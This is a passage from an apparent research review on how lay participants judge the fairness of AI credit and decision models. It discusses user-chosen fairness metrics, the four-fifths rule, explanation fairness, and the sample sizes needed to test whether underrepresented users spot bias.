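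Participants also seemed to care about the cause of a difference in accuracy. When the race with the less accurate model also had much less training data, they did not clearly prefer any of the three options. They were more inclined to accept the difference when that race had more data, since a shortage could not be the cause. A metric that compares only accuracies would give the same result in both cases, so the participants' ratings reflected a relevant factor that the metric leaves out. However, the participants were young and highly educated, and their ratings are a poor guide to what patients would accept.

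Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, let people without AI expertise choose the standard for fairness. In individual sessions, 26 potential decision subjects worked with data on 1,000 credit customers. They picked the features on which the system should treat people fairly, ranked them, matched each with a metric and decided how much inequality was acceptable. Their choices extended far beyond legally protected features, and they set stricter limits than experts usually do. Some preferred to design their own metrics.

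Whether a system counts as fair can depend solely on the limit chosen. If a bank approves 60% of men and 50% of women, the women's rate is 83% of the men's, which passes the four-fifths test. The difference also just meets another common limit of ten percentage points. A customer who accepts a difference of at most five points would call the bank unfair. Researchers who relied on the four-fifths test would record her answer as an error, even if she knew both approval rates exactly.

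A sample of 26 cannot show how common such views are, but the method of Luo and colleagues suggests a better test. Researchers could first ask participants which differences they would consider unfair, then show them the system and ask what they think its approval rates are. Someone who believes that a bank approves women and men equally, when it approves women at half the rate of men, is wrong about a fact. Better explanations can correct that mistake, but there is no reason to expect them to change the mind of someone who knows the rates and accepts them because they have a different standard of fairness.

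### Do underrepresented users judge less accurately?

None of the experiments in this section measured whether ratings track actual fairness less well among underrepresented users than among other people. Goyal and colleagues came closest by checking whether men rated the study's biased models differently than other participants did. They found almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.045, p = 0.40). With 350 people, the true correlation is unlikely to be much above 0.15, so any difference in ratings was probably small. But this analysis combined participants with and without explanations, and both kinds of bias, so it cannot show whether explanations exposed the bias to women more often than to men. The study had too few non-binary participants to analyse separately.

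Daish and colleagues recruited 24 African American and 24 White participants, with equal numbers of women and men in each group, but do not report results by the participants' own race or sex. Tong and colleagues also do not report how the answers of Black and White participants differed. The only result here about a small group is the unanimous judgment of the 19 non-binary participants in the loan studies, which the researchers call anecdotal.

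Popoola and Sheppard use the term "epistemic fairness" to mean that all groups are equally able to understand explanations and act on them. They conclude that no existing metric of explanation fairness measures this. A company could therefore pass every published test of explanation fairness even if only its better-educated customers could use its explanations.

It isn't obvious whether underrepresented users would be better or worse than others at spotting unfair decisions. Recognising a proxy takes background knowledge. One participant in the study by Goyal and colleagues hesitated over an applicant from Bryn Mawr because they thought it was a women's college, while someone who had never heard of it would have had no reason to hesitate. Similarly, residents of a mostly Black neighbourhood might see at once that a model is using their postcode as a proxy for race, while an outsider with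 a statistics degree might not. But people who are used to deferring to machines could miss the problem even if they know the area well.

An experiment could settle this by showing a fair and an unfair system to people from both groups and comparing the gap between the two systems' ratings in each group. By the earlier calculation, if ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the groups are equally large, detecting a half-point difference between the groups' gaps takes about 1,130 people. Finding out whether an explanation widens or narrows that difference takes about 4,500. The largest experiment here had 818 participants, spread over eleven versions.
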